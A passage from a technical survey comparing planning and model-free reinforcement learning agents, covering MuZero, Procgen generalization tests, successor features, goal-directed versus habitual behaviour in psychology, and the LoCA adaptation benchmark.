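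This result is awkward for the theory. The argument for coherence was about an agent that works out each action afresh, but MuZero hardly needed to do that in most of Hamrick and colleagues' environments, because its policy had learned much of what search discovered and could act without it. However, seven of the eight environments tested the agent under the conditions it had trained in, where stored habits should do well, and search ought to matter more in new conditions.

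Hamrick and colleagues tested this in the toy Pacman game. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then put them in new ones, some from the same generator and some of a different type. Searching with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors, helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Search can therefore compensate for some distribution shift if the model is accurate. Even with the simulator, though, performance levelled off well below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

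A second experiment suggests that the value function was holding the agents back, even though their model was perfect. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and relies on the value function to rank them. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban the agent has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the one with the highest estimated value. The agent did much worse this way than when it followed its policy. The value function had learned to evaluate the situations that the policy leads to, and its estimates for other situations were unreliable. MuZero's normal search avoids this problem because the policy steers it away from unusual moves.

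The walled-off slide illustrated this weakness of stored judgements, and Hamrick and colleagues describe a dilemma that follows from it. If the value function and policy fail in new conditions, search that depends on them will fail too. If they succeed, it is unclear why the agent needs a model there. The dilemma applies to planners like MuZero, which look a short way ahead and then rely on a learned value. It applies less to a planner that can simulate all the way to its goal.

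### Agents since MuZero

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a planner of roughly that kind in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Their results are the best evidence here for the theory's prediction. Like PlaNet, their agent learns a latent transition model and chooses actions by searching over action sequences, with no value function. It also has no reward model, so the experimenters give it an image of the target, and it looks for actions that bring its predicted latent states close to the target's. They compared it with five model-free methods that learn from the same recorded data to reach a given target or move in a given direction.

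The task was to steer a ball through small mazes, which each agent could see from above. The training data was always a million steps of random movement, collected in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes. All six methods could reach a 100% success rate on a single fixed maze. Only the planner succeeded reliably in mazes it had not seen, even after training on as few as five mazes. Sobal and colleagues also varied how far the test mazes were from the training mazes, counting the grid cells in which each test maze differed from the nearest training maze. Every method except the planner got worse as this number rose.

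A likely reason is that a wall stops the ball in the same way in every maze. A transition model that has learned this can predict movement in any maze it can see, while a policy has to learn which way to go from each place to each target, and that changes with the walls. The model-free methods did better in a simpler world of two rooms joined by a door, when the layout never changed and good data was plentiful. They succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the planner, which also needed about a hundred times as much computing time per episode. Unlike Anand and colleagues, Sobal and colleagues did not match the agents part for part, so differences in network design may explain some of the gap in the mazes.

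The planner's advantage disappears when the appearance of the world changes. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with altered backgrounds, lighting, camera positions and other visual changes, on six simulated control tasks and four robot-arm tasks. One agent was TD-MPC2, a widely used planner that searches a few steps ahead in a latent space and relies on a learned value function beyond that. It averaged 599 points on the control tasks, compared with 626 for DrQ-v2, a standard model-free agent, and 635 for DreamerV3. On the robot-arm tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 40, DrQ-v2 41 and DreamerV3 64. Model-free methods designed to cope with visual changes did better, with the best scoring 752 on the control tasks and 92 on the robot-arm tasks.

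Park and colleagues attribute the planner's poor performance to two errors. The unfamiliar image gives the planner a wrong latent state, and the transition model then makes the error larger with each simulated step. A model-free agent makes only the first error. DreamerV3's results fit this explanation, since it does not simulate ahead when it acts, though it differs from TD-MPC2 in many other ways. Their method, VIGOR, provides better evidence. It trains TD-MPC2 to encode altered and normal images alike and to make the same predictions from both. This raised the scores to 778 and 132, above every other agent in the comparison. In a follow-up on two of the robot-arm tasks, removing the prediction requirement cut the score to 46% of the full method's, while removing the encoding requirement cut it only to 88%.

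Together, the maze and image experiments suggest that planning helps when the agent's predictions remain accurate in the new conditions and can hurt when they don't. *Before We Adapt* (2026) measured this accuracy directly by training the world models of two agents, TD-MPC (the predecessor of TD-MPC2) and the older Dyna-Q, in one part of a four-room grid and then testing their one-step predictions in the other rooms. How much the predictions worsened depended strongly on how the agent's observations represented the room. This could be because an agent that observes its coordinates receives values in the next room that it never saw in training, whereas a picture of the squares around it may look much the same. However, the experiment changed both the position and the layout, so it can't show which caused the errors.

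A model-free agent can also perform very well in new surroundings if it trains for long enough. According to *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), earlier researchers trained PPO for 2.5 billion steps on a navigation task and found that it did almost perfectly in environments it had not seen. Anand and colleagues' results with unlimited levels suggest that more varied training also helps. The advantage of planning is therefore clearest when the agent has seen few layouts, and it may disappear as training covers more of them.

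### What a score on new levels can show

In DreamerV3's best-known Procgen result, Hafner and colleagues reported a score of 66.0 after 50 million steps, against 64.9 for PPG, a strong model-free method, and 42.8 for PPO. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) audited the released code of twelve Procgen projects and found that PPG's code trains on the full range of levels and holds none back for testing. Matching PPG's score is therefore evidence of skill at Procgen, but not that the skill carries over to new levels.

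Keshari also found that scores on held-out levels can be misleading. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight games and compared them with random play on the same test levels. In Miner, random play scored 1.17. The trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their policy's probabilities, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. A comparison between a planner and PPO can therefore depend on how the experimenter selects PPO's actions. In Heist, the trained agents did no better than random play on new levels with either method. Anand and colleagues' MuZero and Q-learning agents both scored below zero on new levels of Heist. Neither had learned anything useful for the test, so their tie is no evidence about planning.

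Even if an agent does very well on new levels by a sound measure, this does not show which goal it learned, because the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. Newer studies still use this design. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), for example, trains its world model on the first 200 levels of games such as CoinRun and tests on later levels from the same series. CoinRun is the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues found goal misgeneralization, and its generator always puts the coin at the end of the level. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level will therefore do the same thing on every level the generator can produce. As in the corridor, more levels of the same kind would not separate the two, in training or in testing.

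Anand and colleagues define procedural generalization as keeping the logic of the reward fixed while varying the rest. This makes it a good test of competence, but it also means the test cannot distinguish the intended goal from a proxy if the level generator never separates the two. MuZero scored 0.64 on new CoinRun levels, and 0.73 with self-prediction, but these scores are equally consistent with an agent that learned to fetch coins and one that learned to run to the right. Finding out which it learned requires levels where the coin is not at the right end.

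## Taking up a new goal that the agent is given

An agent can also be tested by changing its goal and keeping its surroundings the same, the reverse of testing it on new levels. Planners should have their clearest advantage here, because everything they have learned about how the world works is still true. Suppose that in the two-door maze the small charger now gives a reward of 2 and the large one gives 1. A planner only has to change two entries in its reward table. It then calculates that the left route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the right route 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and goes left on its next run.

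A Q-learning agent has no reward table to change. It has stored values of 0.9 for the left door and 1.62 for the right, and each value combines the old rewards with facts about the maze. If it always takes the door with the higher value and keeps updating these values as before (α = 0.5), it walks to the large charger nine times before the value of the right door falls below 0.9.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the planner was told the new rewards and the Q-learning agent had to discover them. A planner without that help would walk to the large charger once, change that entry to 1, compare 0.81 with 0.9, and go left from then on. It would still adapt sooner than the Q-learning agent, on the second run instead of the tenth. But the maze has only two places where a reward could be. In a large environment, finding the new reward may take most of the agent's effort, and a transition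 model contains no information about where it is. So it matters whether an experimenter tells the agent the new reward or leaves the agent to discover it.

### Replacing the reward model

Writing a new reward model for PlaNet by hand is difficult because the model's input is the latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. If the new goal is "reach the bottom-left room", nobody knows which combination of numbers stands for that room. The usual solution is to relabel stored experience with the new rewards and train a new reward model on it.

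*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) presents a version of DreamerV3 that avoids this step. In its reward model, a network estimates a few human-readable properties from the latent state, such as the agent's x and y coordinates, and a hand-written rule computes the reward from them. If the goal is one square of a grid, the predicted probability of reward is the probability that x matches the goal times the probability that y does. To change the goal, the experimenter rewrites the rule.

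In one set of experiments, agents learned to reach the middle of the top-right room in four-room environments (two flat grids and two 3D worlds) or to push boxes to marked places in Sokoban. The goal was then moved to the opposite side, and the agents planned by tree search with no further learning. An agent that had seen the true coordinates throughout training succeeded in 75.6% of the tests. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, so errors in the learned model lowered success only slightly. Most failures came when the agent started far from the goal. In the larger grid, it succeeded in only two of nine attempts from the most distant start. The only reward was at the goal and the agent had no value function for the new task, so nothing guided its search until a simulated path happened to reach the goal. MuZero does have a value function to guide its search, but that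 function reflects the old goal.

Tamassia and colleagues also tried Dreamer's way of planning: they froze the world model, rewrote the rule, and trained a new actor and critic on simulated experience alone. The agent learned all five new tasks almost immediately. Standard DreamerV3, with relabelled experience and a new reward model, failed on nearly all of them. In two of the five environments it had not reliably learned the original task either, so its failures there are weak evidence about adaptation.

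The method works only if the readable properties mean what the engineer thinks they mean. If the network learns them from the reward alone, it can settle on any labels that predict the reward in training. A rewritten rule may then reward the wrong place, and a competent planner will go there.

### Successor features

An agent can also store something between a world model and a policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features of that step:

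r = φ · w

In the maze, φ could have two entries, one for reaching the small charger and one for reaching the large one. The weights w are the rewards for each, which were (1, 2) originally and are now (2, 1). The successor features of an action are the discounted features that the agent can expect to collect if it takes the action and then follows a policy π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

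Since w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum, and the value of the action is

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = ψ^π(s, a) · w

For the robot at the entrance, ψ is (0.9, 0) for the left door and (0, 0.81) for the right. With the old weights, these give values of 0.9 and 1.62, as before. With the new weights, they give 1.8 and 0.81, so the robot immediately goes left. It makes the same choice as the planner, using one multiplication per door and no simulation.

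However, ψ depends on π, the policy the agent was following when it learned the features. Suppose room B also has a side door to a third charger, which gave no reward in training. The old policy always walked on from B to C, so the successor features of the right-hand door are (0, 0.81, 0), with a zero for the third charger. Now the three chargers give rewards of 1, 0 and 3. With the stored features, the right-hand door has a value of 0 and the left-hand door 0.9, so the robot goes left, although going to the third charger has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the entrance. A planner would find the third charger, because a transition model records where the side door leads whether or not the old policy used it.

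*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) makes the same point with two small decision problems and then tests it on a 10 × 10 grid. When the start and goal moved by one cell, an agent with successor features lost much less performance than a comparable Q-learning agent. When the goal moved from corner to corner and both agents explored at random again after each move, the successor-feature agent averaged 34.5 steps per episode and the Q-learning agent 99.5. But when exploration stayed at a constant 30%, the successor-feature agent learned the first goal and then ran out of time on the others. The old features helped when the best policy changed a little but hindered learning when it changed a lot.

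Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to keep the successor features of several old policies. For a new w, the agent values every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the collection. If the values are exact, the result is at least as good as every old policy. Had the robot once learned to visit the third charger, it would now go there. Barreto and colleagues also prove that the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

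2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest old w + ε)

where φ_max is the size of the largest feature vector and ε is the error in the stored values. So an agent should do well on a new task if it has solved a similar one. The guarantee is loose, though. With γ = 0.9 and a nearest old task only 0.1 away, it allows a loss of 2, which is more than any route in the original maze was worth.

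In practice the method did much better than that. In one experiment, the agent collected three kinds of objects in a four-room world, and the reward for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much per task as a method that reuses old policies directly, which in turn earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The agent with successor features had to estimate each new w from the rewards it received. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-joint arm, the agent received w directly. It trained on four target positions and also improved on eight others it had never practised.

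An agent that keeps a collection of old policies is still limited to what those policies can reach. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that successor features can quickly evaluate an old policy under a new reward but cannot directly produce the best policy for it. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) tries to avoid depending on a policy by modelling the whole range of long-term outcomes in the recorded data, so that the agent can pick the best outcome for the new reward.

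A more common approach is to train one network on many random values of w, so that each w selects its own policy and successor features. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) place such methods in a common scheme in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. They define "zero-shot" strictly, ruling out both further training and planning at test time, on the grounds that planning produces behaviour that was not already in the learned representation. They trace the methods' errors to three sources: an incomplete search over policies, a poor representation of the new reward, and imperfect learning. In a grid world of 104 cells, small enough to compute every error exactly, the methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in which source the errors came from.

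These agents can pursue a goal that nobody specified, even when someone gives them the correct reward. They usually find w by least squares, choosing the w that gives the smallest average squared error on a sample of states with known rewards. Most states in a large environment have little or no reward, so they dominate the average. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fitted w can then assign high rewards to low-reward states and low rewards to the states that matter.

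### Planning towards a target, or away from it

Sobal and colleagues' planner, which coped best with new mazes, needs neither a reward model nor a w. It learns from reward-free recordings and minimizes a cost, the distance between its predictions and the target. Changing the task means changing this cost.

The agent's new goal was to stay away for 100 steps from a pursuer that always took the shortest path towards it. Reversing the sign of the planner's cost made it maximize its distance from the pursuer. Four of the five model-free methods could not be tested because they learn only to reach a target. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance corresponds to the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move in any direction in that space. Reversing the direction towards the pursuer makes it run away. With no extra training for either, the planner escaped more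 often than HILP and kept further from the pursuer.

This is the clearest case of a planner taking up a new goal, but the world was two rooms seen from above, and the new task used the same notion of distance as the old one. HILP lost to the planner even though it received the new goal just as directly and had been better at reaching targets in the same two rooms, where it succeeded every time. This may be because running directly away from a pursuer can lead into a corner, which a planner can predict.

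Sobal and colleagues also varied the recordings, using 23 datasets across their two environments. With only a few thousand steps of data, the planner still reached nearly half of its targets and beat every model-free method. The four target-reaching methods failed when the recordings were too short to contain a whole trip between distant points, because they had practised only on targets within a single recording. The planner could combine movements from many recordings, and HILP could follow a direction across them. Recordings of almost random movement also hurt the target-reaching methods much more than the planner or HILP.

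In another dataset, no recording passed through the door between the rooms. HILP still succeeded in every test, while the planner succeeded in 34.4% and the others in 8% to 26%. To reach a new goal on the far side of the door, the planner has to make a prediction that its data never covered. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a diverse set of world models, which often predict poorly when a new goal involves unfamiliar combinations of familiar states and actions.

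### When the agent has to discover the reward

Anand and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of MuZero and a model-free agent on new tasks, using the matched Q-learning agent from their Procgen study. They trained both agents on Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as picking up or pushing an object. In ML-1, one part of the suite, only the target's position changes between training and testing, and both agents did almost perfectly. ML-10 and ML-45 are harder because the agents train on 10 or 45 tasks and are then tested on tasks they have never seen. The agents trained on camera images for 50 million steps, were tested, and then trained on the new tasks for another 10 million steps. The table shows their success rates.

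| Benchmark | Stage | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| ML-10 | New tasks, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| ML-10 | New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| ML-45 | Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| ML-45 | New tasks, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| ML-45 | New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

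MuZero succeeded almost four times as often as the Q-learning agent on the new ML-10 tasks, but it still failed on about three quarters of its attempts. On ML-45 its lead was smaller and disappeared after fine-tuning. Both agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, and MuZero learned faster than the Q-learning agent, though only slightly on ML-45. Image reconstruction, which had helped MuZero on new Procgen levels, made little difference to the zero-shot results.

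In the zero-shot test, MuZero kept the reward model, value function and policy it had learned on the training tasks, so it was still searching for actions that would have earned reward in those tasks. Its successes probably reflect similarities between the old tasks and the new ones. These results look poor for a planner, but they show how well old goals carry over to new tasks and give little evidence about how well a planner pursues a new goal once it has one.

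Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The model learned from data that the agent gathered while pursuing the training tasks, so it may be inaccurate in situations that matter for other tasks. Its training also depended on task rewards, so it may favour features that were useful only for the old tasks. During fine-tuning, the agent still had to discover the new reward even if its model could already predict how the arm moved, and they think this exploration may be the main bottleneck. MuZero also received only the last 15 frames, which may be too few to identify the task. They also point to meta-learning agents, which are trained to adapt quickly and succeeded on 32% to 40% of the new tasks after a few attempts. The comparison is rough because those agents had eight times as much training and received the exact state instead of images, but the meta-learning agents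 may have learned better ways to explore.

Some of the same researchers tested the first two explanations by removing task rewards from the first stage of training. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023), agents first explored using a curiosity reward. This reward was the error of a network trained to predict the output of a second, fixed random network for each observation. The error is large in unfamiliar situations, so the agents seek them out. The agents then trained on the reward from an ordinary task, without being able to relabel their earlier experience.

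The experiments tested every pairing of the two kinds of agent across the two stages, exploration and task training. One agent was MuZero with self-prediction and the other was a matched Q-learning agent, so most of a network's parts could move from one to the other. The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and building tools. Agents explored for 150 million steps and then trained on the task for one million. The score in the table is the geometric mean of the success rates, which gives more credit for rare achievements than the total reward does.

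| Exploration | Training on the task | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent that was model-based in both stages did best by a wide margin. Switching to model-free learning for the task gave a lower reward than having no exploration stage. A model-free agent does not use the dynamics model, so it lost part of what was learned in the first stage. However, DreamerV3 scored 14.5 with one million steps and no exploration stage, so the best agent's 150 million steps of curiosity-driven exploration gave it only a modest lead over a different planner trained from scratch.

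To find out which parts mattered, Walker and colleagues reset some of them before the second stage. Resetting the dynamics model lowered performance, and resetting the policy as well lowered it further. Resetting the initial reward and value predictions made no difference. This makes sense because they represented the goal of finding novelty, which no longer applied. The policy's importance fits less well with the account that treats habits as tied to the old goal, on which a policy should transfer poorly. Here the policy had learned how to move around and use objects, and it steered MuZero's search towards sensible actions.

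The advantage depended on how much of the world stayed the same. In RoboDesk, a simulated arm at a table with the same objects in both stages, model-based exploration helped the agent learn nine tasks faster than one that started from scratch, though both ended at about the same level. In Meta-World, where the new tasks involved new objects, model-based exploration gave a small lead for about the first 20 million frames, and model-free exploration seemed to do harm. Walker and colleagues think only knowledge of the arm carried over, which was not enough.

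*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a theoretical comparison of planners with agents that imitate an expert. If the reward for each task is known, a planner that has explored for K episodes comes within roughly 1/√K of the best performance on every task, however many tasks there are. An imitator may need data in proportion to the number of tasks. If the rewards are unknown, the planner's guaranteed gap from the best performance becomes roughly 1/(κ√K), where κ measures how thoroughly exploration can cover the features that the rewards depend on. Poor coverage makes κ small and the guarantee weak, which fits Anand and colleagues' suspicion that exploration was the bottleneck.

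An agent can discover a new goal quickly if it already knows what kinds of reward to expect. In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) gave an agent with successor features no labelled states and no description of the task, only the rewards it received as it acted. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward weights w and a region of other values consistent with the rewards so far. At each step it follows the policy with the highest predicted return under any w in that region. If the prediction is wrong, the next few rewards rule that w out. On simulated control tasks, the agent needed a handful of episodes to identify the reward, and it eventually matched or beat the usual method, which used far more labelled data. It never searched over action sequences, because its earlier training had already paired each possible w with a policy.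 The paper proves a guarantee for this method that holds only when the new reward, apart from random noise, is a weighted sum of the agent's existing features.

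## Noticing that a reward has changed

A reward can also change without anyone telling the agent. Suppose the reward for the large charger in the two-door maze drops from 2 to 0.5, and the robot learns this on a few runs that start in room C, next to the charger, and never pass through the entrance. The test is which door the robot picks the next time it is at the entrance.

A planner with a table of rewards changes one entry, calculates that the right-hand route is worth 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405 and the left-hand route 0.9, and goes left on its first attempt. A Q-learning agent has corrected only its value for the last move, the one out of room C. Its value for the right-hand door is still 1.62, so it goes right. More runs from room C would not change that door's value.

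### How psychologists tell planning from habit

Psychologists have run this kind of test on animals since the early 1980s and call it outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with something unpleasant. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. A rat that presses because it wants the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. If the lever still delivered food, a rat pressing out of habit could learn from the unwanted food to stop, and the two kinds of behaviour would look alike.

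*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a current test of whether animals respond to a change in a reward's value. Mice earned one flavour of a liquid food by pressing a lever. Before each test they had 45 minutes of free access either to that flavour or to a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other.

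Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) explain in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* that animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. They match habits to model-free learning and goal-directed action to model-based learning, as Sutton and Barto's textbook does. Habits are harder to produce in people. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy volunteers by overtraining them, and failed each time. The same paper warns that devaluation tasks are simple enough to solve in many ways, so it is hard to infer the mechanism from behaviour alone.

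Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that gives evidence on almost every trial. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial they chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two coloured screens, its usual screen 70% of the time and the other 30%. They then made a second choice on that screen, and this choice sometimes paid money. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

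The most informative trials are those where someone wins after landing on the screen their symbol doesn't usually lead to. Suppose symbol A leads to the green screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen otherwise, while symbol B does the reverse. Someone picks A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before a win. A planner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value and favors B, which leads there more often. If both screens were worth 0.5 before and the win raises blue to 0.6, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner switches to B.

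People used both model-free learning and planning. They tended to repeat a symbol after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the tendency depended on whether the symbol had led to its usual screen, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. The task may have kept the share of planning down, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version gave people little incentive to plan.

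*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a variant with separate phases for learning, relearning and testing. A learner with a model can update it during relearning and then make the best choice as soon as testing begins. The standard test for artificial agents has a similar structure.

### Local Change Adaptation

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, called Local Change Adaptation or LoCA. The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching T2 always pays 2. Reaching T1 pays 4 at first and 1 later, and nothing else pays anything. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The experiment has three phases:

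1. The agent trains with T1 paying 4 until it has finished learning.
2. T1 drops to 1, without any signal. The agent now starts every episode inside the zone around T1, so all it can discover is that T1 pays less than before.
3. The agent trains with the new rewards from starting points that let it explore everywhere. At regular intervals the experimenters pause training, start the agent about halfway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

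An ideal planner goes to T2 from the start of the third phase. In the first phase it learned T2's location and reward, and in the second it learned that T1 had become worse.

The first environment was a grid 25 cells long and 4 wide, with a discount factor of 0.97. Since 0.97²³ is about 0.5, doubling a reward makes up for about 23 extra steps. Before the drop, T1's reward is twice T2's, so the agent should go to T1 unless T1 is more than about 23 steps farther away. After the drop, T2's reward is twice T1's, so the agent should go to T2 unless T2 is that much farther away. Hardly any cell in a grid this long is 23 steps closer to one end than to the other, so the best route reverses almost everywhere outside the zone, although the reward changed in only one place. For example, from a cell 12 steps from both ends, T2 is always worth 2 × 0.97¹² ≈ 1.39, while T1 is worth 2.78 before the drop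 and 0.69 after it.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured regret, which adds up the agent's failures during the third phase:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × (training steps between tests)

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in test i that reach T2. Suppose an experimenter tests an agent every 500 steps, and the agent reaches T2 in none of its episodes in the first test, half in the second, and all from then on. Its regret is 500 + 250 = 750. An agent that goes to T2 from the start has a regret of 0.

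The table gives regrets in thousands of steps. The middle column shows regrets for agents that learned the new task from scratch, and the last column shows regrets for agents that went through the first two phases. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method, related to Q-learning, that passes each reward back over many earlier moves at once. Value iteration uses the learned model to recalculate the value of every state repeatedly until the values settle.

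| Method | From scratch | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Learned model, one value update per step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Learned model, full value iteration | 7.29 | 0 |
| Learned model, full value iteration, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |

For the last row, van Seijen and colleagues added an irrelevant random variable that multiplied the number of states by five. This made the planner about as slow as Sarsa(λ) when both learned from scratch, but the planner's LoCA regret stayed at 0. It also stayed at 0 when they cut the planner's learning rate to a tenth. The test therefore separates planning from general learning speed, which ordinary comparisons of sample efficiency combine.

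### MuZero gets partial credit

Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley with the car almost stopped. Near the top, every action pushed the car towards T1, so it could not turn back.

MuZero's best regret was 2.24 thousand, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa(λ). When they learned the new task from scratch, the same version of MuZero did slightly worse than Sarsa(λ), with 15.21 thousand against 12.55 thousand. So MuZero reused something from the earlier phases, but it fell short of an ideal planner on a simple task. Its regret also depended on how much random noise the experimenters added to the first step of its search. The noise makes MuZero consider actions its policy would normally ignore. Regret, in thousands,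 was 5.93 with 10% noise, 2.24 with 20% and 4.35 with 40%. With 60% or more, MuZero no longer settled on the right behaviour. Doubling the number of simulations per move made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that parts of MuZero are too closely tied to the policy it trained with.

They also tried PlaNet, which seemed a better candidate because it has no value function. It could not learn Mountain Car, probably because reaching either end takes 80 to 120 steps, far more than in the sparse-reward tasks it had solved before. They gave it no score, because an agent must learn the original task before its adaptation can be tested.

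### A model-free agent that beat two planners

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, objected to giving partial credit. Almost any learning method will eventually recover in the third phase, when the agent can go anywhere, and how fast it recovers depends on exploration and learned features as well as planning. They instead test the agent during the second phase, from starting points across the environment, while it still trains only inside the zone. An agent counts as adaptive only if it comes close to the best possible return in both the first and second phases.

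They first tried this on three simple planners in a version of the grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned a model and used it to update one state's value per step. The first updated a randomly chosen state. The second updated the state it was in. The third updated a random state like the first, but its model predicted two steps ahead instead of one. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only the first adapted.

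Sarsa(λ) also failed, as expected of a model-free method, but it scored higher than the two planners that failed because it kept walking to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time. The planners mostly moved back and forth and collected no reward.

A planner can get stuck like this if it updates only the state it is in. Suppose the zone covers all cells within four steps of T1. During the second phase, the agent learns that the cell at the edge of the zone is worth 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. It never visits the cells outside, so they keep their old values of about 3.43 at five steps from T1 and 3.33 at six. Now the experimenters start the agent outside the zone. It walks towards T1 because the values rise in that direction, but at five steps the next cell is worth only 0.89, so it turns round. At six steps, the cell it has just left looks best again, so it keeps alternating between these two cells until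 the episode ends.

This result counts against the prediction that a planner's errors will look like the pursuit of one wrong goal. The planner had correctly recorded the new reward, but most of its stored values were still based on the old one, and the combination suited neither goal. Sarsa(λ)'s values were all out of date, so they were at least consistent with each other.

The choice of measure also matters a lot. Planning that updates only the current state had a regret of 1.72 in the original test, which is close to ideal. That agent recovered quickly once it could revisit the rest of the grid. The same method fails completely in the stricter test.

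### Four ways to fail

Wan and colleagues identify four reasons why an agent with a learned model may not adapt.

1. Its planning relies on a value function that it updates only for the states it visits.
2. Its model's predictions depend on the policy it followed during training.
3. It keeps a large store of old experience, which interferes with the new.
4. It keeps a small store, and its neural network forgets what it knew about places it has not visited recently.

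Wan and colleagues link MuZero to the failure to update unvisited states, even though it trains on stored experience from all over the environment. Whenever MuZero searches, it saves an improved estimate of the current state's value with the experience, and it later trains its value function towards these saved estimates. During the second phase, the estimates for states outside the zone date from when T1 gave a reward of 4, so training on them reinforces the old values. This is a proposed explanation of the earlier result, as Wan and colleagues did not run MuZero on their own version of the test.

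The model depends on a policy because it predicts several steps ahead. Suppose T1 is to the left and the agent has learned to go left. If it steps right from cell 10, its policy then takes it left, so after two steps it is back in cell 10. A two-step model therefore learns that going right from cell 10 leads to cell 10. This was accurate for the old policy, but it hides the route to T2, and nothing in the second phase corrects it. In the original grid, Van Seijen and colleagues found that going from a one-step to a five-step model helped the agent learn from scratch, cutting regret from 42.98 to 34.51 thousand. But it made the agent much worse at adapting to a change, raising the LoCA regret from 1.68 to 34.77.

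### PlaNet and DreamerV2 with old and new data

The other two failures appeared when Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, on a task called ReacherLoCA. The agent sees camera images of a two-jointed arm and has to hold its tip over one of two targets in opposite corners. To make sure PlaNet could learn the original task, they had it simulate about 100,000 futures per decision, ten times its usual number, and look 50 actions ahead instead of 12.

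PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn their world models from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample at random. The experimenters left the buffer alone in one condition, and in the other they emptied it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Emptying the buffer gives an agent a big advantage because it signals when something has changed, but both agents failed to adapt in both conditions.

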